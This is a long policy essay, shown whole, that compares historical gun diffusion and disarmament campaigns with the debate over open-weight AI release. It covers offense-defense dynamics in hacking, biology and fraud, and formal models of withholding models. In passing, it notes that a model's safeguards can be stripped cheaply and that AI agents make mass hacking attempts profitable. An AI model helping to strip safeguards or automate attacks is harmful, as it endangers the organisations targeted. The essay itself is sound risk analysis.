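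In Michoacán, people armed themselves because the state had failed them, and the armed groups then made governing harder. Guns and weak government usually occur together, so it helps to compare places where guns spread similarly but governments fared differently. When Siad Barre's dictatorship in Somalia collapsed in January 1991, militias looted army depots across the country. In the south, clan factions fought over the capital, Mogadishu, and Somalia had no effective national government for two decades. The jihadist group al-Shabaab still holds large areas.

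The north-west declared independence as Somaliland in May 1991, with just as many loose weapons. Its clans fought each other too, in 1992 and again from 1994 to 1996. In 1993, elders met for about four months in the town of Borama and agreed on a peace charter that made each clan responsible for its militia's actions and gave elders their own chamber of parliament. The new government took over most of the heavy weapons, though households mostly kept their rifles. It also put many militiamen on its payroll as soldiers and police. It paid for this with loans from traders and customs revenue from the port of Berbera.

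Somali relatives traditionally pay compensation as a group when one of them kills an outsider, so they have a reason to restrain a violent young man. Payments through Enga's village courts gave clans there a similar reason. In Somaliland, a government with some police and revenue supported the Somali compensation system, while in southern Somalia the faction leaders earned more from war than they could expect from a settlement.

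Somaliland and the south differed in more than guns and elders. One large clan family, the Isaaq, dominates Somaliland, while several strong rivals claimed Mogadishu. Foreign troops and aid money also poured into the south in the early 1990s and gave the factions more to fight over. The comparison shows that people can build a working state while most families keep a rifle, but not that the rifles helped. The rifles also limit how far such a state can reach, though a supporter of equal access would defend this as self-determination. In 2023, clan fighters around Las Anod, in the east, drove out Somaliland's army because they didn't want to be part of Somaliland.

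### Yemen and Switzerland

Gun-rights supporters often cite Switzerland, while their opponents often cite Yemen. The Small Arms Survey estimates that in 2017 Yemen had about 53 civilian guns per 100 people and Switzerland about 28. Switzerland has fewer than one homicide a year per 100,000 people. In Yemen, according to the Survey, officials reported about 4,000 deaths a year in disputes over land and water before the current war, or about 17 per 100,000 people. Having twice as many guns per person can hardly account for a difference that large.

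Switzerland and Yemen have had quite different rules on guns. A Swiss buyer needs a permit for most guns, and the authorities check for a criminal record and signs that the buyer may be dangerous. Carrying a loaded gun in public requires a second permit, and applicants have to show a need and pass a test. Conscripts keep their rifles at home, but since 2007 the army has barred most of them from keeping ammunition there. In much of Yemen, men carried rifles openly and bought them at markets. The government banned guns in the main cities in 2007 but had little power to enforce such rules in tribal areas.

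Switzerland and Yemen also differ in how people settle disputes. A Swiss farmer who falls out with his neighbour over a boundary can go to court and expect the police to enforce the ruling. In rural Yemen, tribal mediators settled many disputes, but the losing side could refuse to comply, and then both families needed guns. The guns people kept because the courts were weak also let tribes keep out the police and tax collectors who might have made the courts work. Yemen is also far poorer than Switzerland, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between them comes from the courts.

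Switzerland and Yemen offer little evidence that armed civilians deter attackers. The Swiss are safe with most of their guns locked away at home, so burglars and robbers rarely meet an armed victim. In Yemen, rifles in most houses did not stop the Houthi movement from seizing the capital in 2014 and taking over army stocks of heavy weapons. Guns at home also add to Swiss suicides, which homicide figures leave out. In 2003 an army reform roughly halved the number of soldiers, and so the number of army guns in homes. Reisch and colleagues (2013), in *Change in Suicide Rates in Switzerland Before and After Firearm Restriction*, found that suicides then fell among men of military age, and that suicides by other methods offset only about a fifth of the drop in gun suicides.

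### Disarming Karamoja

Karamoja is a dry region in north-eastern Uganda where herders have long raided each other for cattle. In 1979, after the dictator Idi Amin fell, they looted an army barracks and got large numbers of rifles. Other armed herders live across the borders, including the Turkana and Pokot in Kenya and the Toposa in South Sudan.

In December 2001 the Ugandan government asked the Karimojong to hand in their guns and promised to protect them. It collected about 10,000 of an officially estimated 40,000. In 2002 the army moved many of its soldiers away to fight the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group further west. The Bokora, one of the Karimojong groups, had given up more guns than their neighbours. The Jie and the Matheniko, who had kept more guns, took the Bokora's cattle. Many Bokora fled to the towns, and others bought guns again.

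The violence continued for years. Human Rights Watch cites records from only a handful of reporting sites, which show 474 raids and 1,057 deaths between July 2003 and August 2006. That is about 12 raids a month, with an average of about two deaths in each. The region had roughly one million people, so the death rate was at least 33 per 100,000 a year.

From 2006 the army collected guns by force. Soldiers surrounded villages at dawn and searched them, and in many places they beat, tortured or killed people. Uganda's Office of the Prime Minister's *Karamoja Integrated Disarmament and Development Programme* (2007) paired the campaign with plans for recovery and development. The army also guarded herds in camps next to its barracks. According to the Pulitzer Center, the army said it had collected almost 30,000 guns over a decade. The center's reporter watched an official ask a group of villagers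 whether they had any complaints. After a silence, they murmured that they had none.

Raids became much rarer in the 2010s. A herder near the Kenyan border told the journalist Oluka that in the early 1990s he had killed three men who came to steal his cattle. By the time Oluka visited, the Ugandan government's disarmament campaign had taken most of the guns on its side of the border, while Kenya had delayed disarming the Turkana. Oluka calls the result a "mini-arms race" that the Karimojong could not escape.

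The calm ended around 2019. Raiders got new guns from Kenya and South Sudan, and in July 2021 Uganda began another disarmament campaign. On 30 April 2022, when men from Karamoja and Kenya were raiding again, the army burnt more than 378 guns at an airstrip (The Ugandan, *Over 378 guns collected from Karimojong warriors have been burnt*, 2022). In one search the security forces took 31 guns and arrested 129 people, most of them Turkana (NTV Uganda, *UPDF recovers 31 guns in Karamoja operation*). More than 40,000 Turkana and 30,000 Pokot herders were in Uganda at the time because of drought in Kenya. Their animals would have died if Uganda had turned them away, but letting them in with guns put the disarmed Karimojong at risk.

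Kenya has since run its own operations against armed Turkana and Pokot. The EastAfrican's *Small arms* argues that disarmament in Karamoja should have been followed by disarmament in Kenya and the rest of the border region. The Ugandan campaign continues on a smaller scale. According to KFM's *Over 80 guns recovered from Karimojong warriors*, the army kept troops in place during a more recent voluntary phase to stop people from rearming across the border, and recovered just over 80 guns in three months. The average over the first decade was about 750 in three months. The number may have fallen because few guns are left or because people have learned to hide them.

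### Disarming Jonglei

Jonglei, in what is now South Sudan, had the same problem, with far more deaths. After a 2005 peace agreement ended Sudan's long civil war, the southern army decided to disarm the Lou Nuer, a cattle-herding people with a large youth militia known as the White Army. The Lou Nuer objected that their rivals, the Murle, would keep their guns. The army went ahead in early 2006 and collected about 3,000 weapons, but the Small Arms Survey estimated that some 1,600 people died in the fighting. Later that year, a UN-supported campaign in nearby Akobo peacefully collected more than 1,000 guns after local leaders agreed to it.

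Many Lou Nuer were then exposed to Murle raids, and they rearmed. In March 2009 they attacked Murle villages and killed about 450 people, and Murle fighters killed about 250 in Akobo the next month. In August 2011 a Murle attack killed about 600 Lou Nuer. Thousands of Lou Nuer fighters marched on the Murle town of Pibor that December, and UN investigators counted almost 900 deaths on both sides over the following weeks.

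The government tried again in March 2012, this time across the whole state at once, and reported collecting more than 11,000 guns. Soldiers abused many Murle civilians during the campaign, and the abuses helped a Murle rebellion find recruits when it broke out in August. Disarmament in the Murle area collapsed. In July 2013 Lou Nuer fighters attacked the Murle again and killed several hundred people. The campaign officially applied to everyone, but this was of little use when one side saw the army as an enemy.

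These campaigns are the best evidence that defenders of equal access have, because they show the protective value of a gun more directly than anything else in small arms research. The Bokora and the Lou Nuer gave up guns while their rivals kept theirs, and the promised protection failed. Raiders then shifted their attacks to the disarmed groups, as deterrence would predict, and the people who had lost their guns thought it worth selling cattle to replace them.

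The same cases offer much less support for the view that everyone is safer when everyone is armed. Karamoja had frequent deadly raids before 2001, when nearly every group had rifles, and its safest years came after the army had taken most of the guns on the Ugandan side. In Jonglei, both the Lou Nuer and the Murle were heavily armed by 2011, and they killed each other in larger numbers than before. So a community that disarms alone is in danger, but if its neighbours disarm too, it may be better off than if they had all stayed armed.

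### Arms embargoes

Arms embargoes, which try to limit access from outside, are often uneven too, because they do the most harm to the side that has no weapons yet. In September 1991 the United Nations banned arms deliveries to all of Yugoslavia. Bosnian Serb forces got most of what they needed from the Yugoslav army, while the Bosnian government started with very little and had to smuggle in the rest. The government's supporters argued for years that the embargo favoured the aggressor.

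The worst failure of protection happened in the town of Srebrenica. In 1993 the UN declared it a safe area, and the Bosnian government forces there agreed to hand in their weapons in exchange. They handed in only some, mostly the heavier ones. A few hundred lightly armed Dutch peacekeepers were guarding the town when Bosnian Serb forces captured it in July 1995 and murdered about 8,000 men and boys. More rifles might not have saved the town from tanks and artillery, but the people there had given up some of their weapons for protection they did not get.

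Bosnia is an extreme case, and studies of many embargoes are more favourable. In *United Nations Arms Embargoes* (2007), Fruchart, Holtom and colleagues reviewed the UN embargoes imposed since 1990. The targeted governments and rebels behaved better in about a quarter of cases, and in nearly half of those where UN peacekeepers were present. Peacekeepers can watch borders and airfields, but the UN also tends to send them to places where the parties have already agreed to stop fighting, so some of the difference would probably exist without them.

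Hultman and Peksen (2017), in *Successful or Counterproductive Coercion?*, looked at deaths instead, using African civil wars from 1989 to 2005. They found that arms embargoes reduced the intensity of the fighting, while economic sanctions increased it. This fits Benson and Ramsay's finding that small arms imports make wars deadlier. But the Security Council chooses where to impose embargoes, and may do so when a war is at its worst and likely to calm down anyway.

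Embargoes therefore seem to save lives on average and can still be disastrous for a group that an armed enemy is trying to destroy.

### Disarming both sides at once

Disarming both sides together would avoid the danger of uneven disarmament, but each side gains by cheating, since a neighbour who has disarmed is easier to attack. Barbara Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argues that this is the main reason civil wars rarely end in agreement. Between 1940 and 1990, negotiators settled 55 per cent of wars between states but only 20 per cent of civil wars. Armies keep their weapons after a war between states, whereas rebels who make peace usually have to surrender theirs to a government they have no reason to trust. Walter found that settlements mostly held if an outside power promised to protect both sides while they disarmed, and mostly failed if none did.

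Sierra Leone is the best example of disarmament working. In May 2001 the rebels of the Revolutionary United Front and the Civil Defence Forces, a pro-government militia that grew out of groups of village hunters, agreed to disarm at the same time. They went district by district, so that neither side had to give up the whole country at once. A UN force that reached about 17,500 soldiers supervised them. By January 2002 some 72,000 fighters had gone through the programme and handed in about 42,000 weapons, and the war has not resumed.

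Simultaneous disarmament was only part of the reason. The rebels may also have disarmed because they were losing. British troops had intervened in 2000, the rebels had suffered heavy losses near the Guinean border, and sanctions were putting pressure on their patron, Charles Taylor of Liberia. Even so, beaten rebels often hide their guns and go on fighting, and those in Sierra Leone mostly didn't.

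In Cambodia a similar plan failed. The 1991 peace agreement required all four armies to gather in camps and disarm under UN supervision. The Khmer Rouge refused in 1992, and the UN's roughly 16,000 soldiers had no mandate to force anyone to disarm. The other armies would not continue without the Khmer Rouge, and the UN stopped the process after about a quarter of the soldiers had entered the camps. The Khmer Rouge fought on until the late 1990s.

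Herders on the Uganda-Kenya border are in a harder position than the fighters in Sierra Leone because they have no single commander who could sign for them, and no force operates on both sides of the border. In September 2019 the two countries' presidents signed an agreement on peace and development in the region. Mr Akuja, a Kenyan leader there, told The EastAfrican that within a month of herders crossing into Uganda, officials are usually called in to settle conflicts over illegal guns.

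## The argument that open AI protects defenders, compared with guns

Supporters of open AI fear something like what happened to the Bokora and the Lou Nuer, who gave up guns while their neighbours kept theirs. They argue that if governments or companies keep capable models away from ordinary people, criminals will get the models anyway and nobody else will be able to keep up. Many supporters therefore favour open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) so that anyone can download, run and modify the model.

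### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a broad version of this argument in his 10 August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*. He proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He expects superintelligence, AI that surpasses human ability, within a few years and wants everyone to have it.

He supports this with two thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, he argues, trials would be fairer than they are now, when some people can afford much better lawyers than others. Similarly, a single person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost any computer system, but if everyone had it, all systems would become more secure than today because the AI would help harden and update them.

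Both examples compare only two cases, one owner and universal access. Many real options lie in between, such as several competing companies that sell access to a model but block its most dangerous uses. Even if a monopoly is a bad idea, universal access may not be the best alternative. The lawyer example also assumes there is a court. Equally good lawyers make trials fairer because a judge applies the same rules to both sides and the police enforce the ruling.

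In the cybersecurity example, the AI would protect a computer by fixing its software, which works even if the attacker has nothing to fear. A rifle protects a household by deterring raiders, so evidence on whether guns deter attackers tells us little about this kind of protection. The more relevant evidence is what happened with guns before everyone had caught up, and when attackers could choose when to strike.

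### Equal access or stronger defenders

Later in the essay, Zuckerberg also argues that society must make sure defenders always have more power and resources than the people they keep in check. He points out that people in a free society have tools they can use for harm, but that the police and the army have more weapons. With AI, he says, defenders will have more computing power and so get more out of the same models, and they will sometimes have better models too.

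The two claims can both be true. If a city's defenders run 1,000 copies of a model and a gang runs ten, both have the same model, but the defenders can do a hundred times as much with it. But if safety depends on that advantage, giving everyone the model is safe only while the advantage lasts.

Research on guns supports the second claim much better than the first. Cheap rifles on the open market were associated with more civil war, while official imports, which mostly arm soldiers and police, were not. But some governments with more guns used them against their own people. Zuckerberg wants to prevent this by keeping the balance of power in favour of individuals over governments. He doesn't explain how defenders can stay stronger than every criminal while individuals, some of whom are criminals, stay strong enough to check the government.

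It also matters which defenders have the computing power. Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people and to auction extra computing power. A gang that expects a large ransom may bid more than a rural clinic can. The clinic could then be outmatched even if defenders have far more computing power in total, like a household that faces thirty raiders alone.

Zuckerberg also wants AI companies to share unfinished versions of new models with the US government, so the government can secure critical systems early. This is a form of defender-first access, which seems sensible but deliberately makes access unequal by giving selected defenders a capability before the public gets it.

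### Other reasons for open models

About two weeks before the essay, Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) made a narrower case. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. They argue that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers in order to detect, simulate and respond to threats. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

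Some of the reasons are practical. A bank that can't send its private code to another company can check it with a model on its own machines, as *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out. Many organisations also can't afford penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system to find its weak points. AI agents could make such tests much cheaper, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), though the same paper says autonomous agents seem mainly to help attackers.

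Users of closed models also depend on whoever controls access. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites the sudden shutoff of Mythos, an advanced model from the American company Anthropic, as evidence that a foreign government can withdraw access on a whim.

Supporters of open AI often cite the security record of open-source software such as Linux. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) think in *Open-Access AI* that this record carries over only in part. A programmer who finds a flaw in open-source software can find the cause in the code and offer a repair that everyone then receives. Outsiders can test an open-weight model and adjust their own copy, but without the training data they often can't tell why it misbehaves or repair the original. Removing a model's safeguards, by contrast, can cost less than 200 dollars.

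Linux's record shows that many people can make an open program itself secure. But whether open models make hospitals and banks secure depends on what people do with the models, and some will use them to attack.

Fear of concentrated power is a separate reason to support open AI, whether or not it reduces attacks. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), shares Zuckerberg's worry about centralisation but doesn't trust him to fix it, since Meta did so much to centralise social media. Someone who fears that a few companies or governments will control AI could accept more hacking to prevent that.

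### The good guy with a gun

David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, compares the case for open AI to the American saying that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun. He makes the comparison in *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble* (2026), which Open Forum also published as *Balance of terror*. The article responds to Zuckerberg's *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal op-ed of 28 July that preceded the longer essay.

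Wroe doubts that the law-abiding majority would reliably counter criminals, terrorists and hostile states. He argues that strategists found it hard to keep the nuclear peace between two main players, and open access to AI would create 8.3 billion. Even if things eventually settled down, the world might first face a period of severe attacks. He also rejects the idea that the only alternative to open access is a dangerous concentration of power, because elected governments can regulate AI without keeping it for themselves.

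Studies of American carry laws support his comparison, since robberies didn't fall when more citizens could carry guns. The histories of Albania, New Zealand and Enga support his worry about the transition even better, since killing rose sharply in all three while guns were spreading. The nuclear comparison is weaker, because a nuclear standoff has to hold every day and nobody can undo a nuclear strike, while people already share the internet with criminals and recover from most attacks.

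Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* summarises the supporters' reply as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". The reply has some force, because China produces the best open-weight models and an American ban on releasing weights wouldn't remove them. But a hospital without an open model is less exposed than the Bokora were without guns, because it can still rent a closed model, and the best of these are about six months ahead of the open ones. It would be as exposed as the Bokora only if the supplier refused to serve it or cut it off, so this part of the dispute depends on how reliable suppliers are.

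### How an AI model differs from a gun

Supporters can also reply that AI is not much like a gun. The table lists the main differences and which side of the argument each one supports.

| Property | Guns | AI models | Effect on the case for open access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the target | A rifle can't make its owner bulletproof | A model can find and fix flaws in software | Helps, mainly for hacking |
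| Copying | Someone has to make and transport each rifle | A copy costs almost nothing, though running it does not | Mixed |
| Recall | Slow and partial | Impossible after a download | Hurts |
| Ageing | An old rifle still kills | An old model fails against software that newer models have fixed | Helps for hacking, but less for biology |
| Skill | An amateur can shoot but still has to plan the raid | A model can also do some of the planning | Mixed |
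| Identifying the attacker | Victims or witnesses often see him | He can be anonymous and far away | Hurts |
| Peaceful uses | Mainly hunting, sport and guarding animals | Medicine, science, business and much else | Helps |
| More resources for both sides | More guns never use up the targets | More searching can eventually use up the flaws | Helps later, but may hurt first |

Repair is the most important difference. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain why publishing a software flaw often helps defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Physical things are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete solution was to replace the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe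 warned that AI researchers had borrowed the lesson about publishing from software without checking whether it applied to AI.

Cheap copying removes one of the worst features of past arms races, the long wait for weapons that left some Māori tribes exposed to raids. Attackers and defenders can download the same open-weight model on the same day, but they can't all put it to use equally fast. Critical sectors need reliable tools, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there are no standard ways to check the quality of AI tools, which slows defenders down but not attackers. Powerful models also need expensive hardware, which limits small users on both sides.

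AI also makes it worthwhile to carry out attacks that used to be too much work. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that agents needn't be expert hackers, because a criminal can fail many times and still profit from a few successes. Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds and brings in 5,000 dollars. If each attempt takes 100 dollars of a person's time, a success costs 100,000 dollars, far more than it brings in. An agent that makes each attempt for one dollar cuts that to 1,000 dollars, so small clinics and shops become worth attacking.

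Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to be most helpful to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a technology but couldn't have developed it themselves. Publishing a model's weights widens this group to include people who can't afford to train one. Unskilled defenders benefit too, perhaps more than they would from a rifle, because a defensive agent can monitor a network all night, while a rifle only helps if someone is awake to use it.

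Deterrence works less well if nobody knows who attacked. Zuckerberg wants AI companies to help the police identify people who misuse their systems. A company can do this when the model runs on its own computers, but it can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded. Zuckerberg also promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see what users do, which would seem to create the same problem.

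AI's peaceful uses are a good reason to accept more risk from it than from rifles, and Wroe himself calls AI "a possible godsend". But these uses aren't evidence that open models protect anyone from attack. Shevlane and Dafoe leave such benefits out of their analysis for this reason, and note that publishing can be worthwhile even if it makes misuse worse.

### Hacking

Repair works best against hacking, but it may take a while to give defenders the advantage. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled what happens when both sides invest more in finding software flaws. As a simplified example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds the same share of them, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use only the flaws it found and the defender missed.

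| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 100% | 0 |

Giving everyone better tools therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. An article in War on the Rocks explains that the defender eventually finds every flaw there is to find, leaving nothing to exploit. This gives Zuckerberg's claim a basis that the claim that guns protect everyone lacks. But developers keep writing new software with new flaws, so defenders have to keep searching.

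Nobody knows where today's software is on this curve. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) observes that software has more flaws than attackers have had the capacity to exploit. If so, giving attackers more capacity could lead to more attacks before defenders catch up, especially on organisations with weak security.

Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. If each side independently finds 90 of 100 flaws but the defender installs only half of the patches, the attacker can use about 50 flaws, compared with 9 if the defender installed every patch. Some machines, such as old medical devices, may get no patches. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* adds that a cheap model can raise costs if it reports many flaws that aren't real, because someone has to check each one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that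 a defender has to guard every way in, because an attacker needs only one.

Zuckerberg thinks open access will certainly make systems safer once AI can make most of the world's code verifiably secure. As a current example of defensive use, he cites the company Hugging Face, which relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities after a recent security incident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, calls it uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

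The gap between closed and open models gives some defenders a head start. The best open-weight models perform about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on when to release models. Defenders with access to the closed models can use those months to find and fix flaws. That protection comes from unequal access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the gap is narrowing, and if that continues, the protection will shrink.

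### Biological weapons

Zuckerberg treats biological risk as a partial exception. In the July op-ed, he wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). In Meta's August essay, he says AI companies should keep reducing biological and chemical risks in their models, and governments should control dangerous physical materials and approve new treatments faster. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would change the strategy if harmful cases began to appear.

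Defence works differently in biology than in hacking, so a strategy could still be very reliable for hacking even if the most dangerous use needs an exception, though Wroe argues otherwise. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and that HIV still had no vaccine when they wrote. More computing power may not help enough either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker one.

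Equal access to AI also does less for potential victims than equal access to guns. A villager with a rifle can at least shoot back, but a family with a biology model depends on companies and health agencies to test and manufacture a vaccine. Giving everyone such a model could help a few attackers while leaving most people as dependent on others as before.

Controlling materials is a bit like controlling ammunition instead of rifles, and may be more practical. But it relies on the kind of gatekeeping that Zuckerberg wants to avoid elsewhere.

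The riskiest part of Zuckerberg's approach is his plan to adjust after the first harmful cases. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, objects that Zuckerberg never explains how to handle a harm like an engineered pandemic, where there may be no chance to learn from mistakes. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a rival of Meta.) Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is less worried. He notes that most bioterrorists have been very incompetent, and that the median attack in Wikipedia's list killed nobody. He expects AI to make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and thinks governments would ban open models after the first deaths.

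Alexander concedes that AI might improve so fast that nobody attempts an attack in between. Waiting is also a problem because a ban could stop the release of better models but couldn't take back the ones people had already downloaded. If one of those could help with a far deadlier attack, the ban would come too late.

### Fraud

Fraud often exploits people's habits and trust, which are harder to patch than software. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The scam worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that no update can remove from everyone at once.

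Giving the victim the same tool doesn't help much, since being able to fake a voice doesn't protect anyone from a fake call. An AI that screens calls might help, but it would have to be very accurate. Suppose one call in 10,000 is fake, and the system catches every fake but also flags one per cent of genuine calls. It would raise about 100 false alarms for every fake call it caught, and people would soon ignore it.

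Fraudsters can also use a published detector to improve their fakes. Grover's developers, who built a model that writes fake news articles, found that articles that had passed their detector were harder to detect unless they retrained it on many such articles. A bank or a large platform can keep its detector secret and update it often, so the best defence may be central and closed. Simple rules, such as calling back on a known number before sending money, also help and don't require anyone to have AI.

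Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse more often than publishing software flaws does, because misuse of AI often exploits social habits. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion but relies on their work, so it adds little independent support. Shevlane and Dafoe also wrote when AI mostly imitated voices and text. Today's models can also fix software, which makes the conclusion less convincing for hacking but not for fraud.

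### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

Dynamite may be a better comparison than the gun for some uses of AI, because it was enormously useful but owning it did not protect people from it. In her book *Power to the People*, the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin studied how dynamite and the AK-47 spread, and *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (Cronin 2020) summarises her argument. In closed periods of innovation, governments develop the main weapons in secret, as they did with nuclear bombs. In open periods, companies sell new technology to almost anyone, and ordinary people find uses for it that the inventors never intended.

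Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, and people in Oregon could later buy it for 36 cents a pound. Anarchists used it in a wave of attacks that killed or injured thousands of civilians. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes 2020), a book review, reports that the vast majority of 1,291 bombings happened within 150 miles of an explosives factory. This suggests that easy supply mattered, though factories and bombers may both have been common around the same industrial cities.

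The AK-47 made small groups of insurgents at least equal to government forces in close fights. Hammes notes that the insurgents usually started the fight, which made parity a huge advantage.

According to Cronin, such groups look for weapons that are accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and hide, effective, and useful in many situations. An open-weight model has most of these traits. She also found that insurgents have rarely used the most advanced technology and have instead adapted common tools in unexpected ways. If AI follows this pattern, a model some months behind the best could be good enough for many attackers.

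Cronin recommends targeted rules, such as security standards for internet-connected devices, and wants the US government to work with inventors and expect surprises. She doesn't conclude that governments should close off new technology, and thinks it is too late for them to regain control of digital innovation. She wrote this in 2020, when AI was far less capable, and discussed AI only briefly.

According to Hammes, regulation reduced dynamite bombings in Europe, while in the United States they continued until the country dealt with their social causes. Europe and America differed in too many ways for this to be strong evidence, but it suggests that a society can restrict a dangerous tool and keep most of its benefits. Governments could regulate dynamite where it was made and sold, but an open-weight model can be copied without a factory or shop once it is online. Rules for it therefore have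 to apply before release, or to things that attackers still need afterwards, such as computing power, laboratory materials and bank accounts.

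## Formal models of releasing AI to attackers and defenders

Withholding an AI model protects people only if it slows down those who would misuse it, and it does little to slow anyone who can get a similar model elsewhere. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* models this problem mathematically. Other researchers have modelled what happens when attackers and defenders both get better tools. Nobody has the data to settle a particular release decision with these mathematical models, but they help identify which facts matter.

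### Who has to wait

Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can steal a model's weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. Opportunistic attackers act only if the tool is cheap and easy to get. Distributed defenders are the many separate organisations and volunteers who keep software secure, and they often lack the sophisticated adversaries' other ways of getting a model.

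A developer that already has a dangerous model chooses one of four policies:

- Controlled access: people use the model through the developer, which can monitor them and cut them off.
- Defender-first access: selected defenders get the model now, and everyone can download it later.
- Safeguarded open weights: anyone can download the model now, but by default it refuses dangerous requests.
- Minimally restricted open weights: anyone can download it now, with few such safeguards.

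### What release adds to each group

If the developer keeps the model closed, each group looks for a substitute, another model good enough for the same purpose. Commey assumes that a group finds one at a constant rate λ, so it waits 1/λ years on average. The chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt).

Let q be the useful capability that the model gives a group. With immediate release, the group has q from the start. Under restriction, it has q at time t only if it has found a substitute by then, so its expected capability is q(1 − e^(−λt)). Release adds the difference:

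q − q(1 − e^(−λt)) = q·e^(−λt)

The table uses Commey's baseline rates, with q equal to 1 for every group.

| Group | λ per year | Average wait for a substitute | Added by release, at 1 year | Added by release, at 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Distributed defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Opportunistic attackers | Near 0 | Very long | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

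Release adds more to defenders than to sophisticated adversaries, because more of the adversaries would have found a substitute anyway. To that extent, the argument that restriction disarms the wrong people is sound. But release adds most to opportunistic attackers, and the argument that criminals will get the model anyway doesn't apply to them. They still gain nearly the full benefit of release after three years, when it makes little difference to the other two groups.

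Whether release is better than restriction depends on how much harm each group prevents or causes with the capability. Suppose one unit of capability lets defenders prevent 10 units of harm, sophisticated adversaries cause 6, and opportunistic attackers cause 2. At one year, release prevents about 5.0 units of harm and causes about 4.3 (2.3 from sophisticated adversaries and 2.0 from opportunistic attackers), so it is slightly better than restriction. If opportunistic attackers cause 4 units of harm per unit of capability instead of 2, the total harm caused rises to about 6.3 and restriction is better. Commey also counts a one-time penalty for release because nobody can recall the weights, which would favour restriction further.

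Release can also add more to sophisticated adversaries than to defenders. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and adversaries at only 0.2, release adds 0.22 to defenders and 0.82 to adversaries. Release can add more to adversaries even when they find substitutes faster than defenders do, if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

A new supplier can help an attacker who already has others. Mexico's cartels had money and smugglers before 2004, but killings still rose when it became easier to buy assault rifles across the border. In Commey's terms, the cartels' λ was high, but release added to their capability.

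### When a head start for defenders works

Defender-first access creates a head start only if the selected defenders deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute or the public gets the model. A bank that receives the model early but hasn't fixed its software by then gains no protection from the delay.

If defenders deploy at rate μ and the public release comes after τ years, the chance of success is

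μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the sophisticated adversaries' rate. The first part is the chance that defenders finish before adversaries find a substitute. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the public release.

Commey's baseline sets μ at 2.5, so defenders take about five months on average. A three-month window succeeds 42 per cent of the time and a one-year window 70 per cent. An unlimited window would raise this only to 72 per cent, because adversaries get there first in the remaining cases. If defenders took two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year window would succeed only 11 per cent of the time.

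Anthropic has tried such a policy. In April 2026 it gave selected partners early access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by late May the company had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers of open-source software, and the maintainers had patched 75 of them. A patch took two weeks on average, but this figure presumably excludes flaws not yet patched. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

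Later figures look worse. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reports that Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings by November but marked only 217 as fixed. Cornelißen, in *Glasswing* (2026), thinks part of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a misreading of these figures. The record also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. So the overall repair rate is unknown, but for volunteer-run software the main obstacle seems to be fixing flaws rather than finding them.

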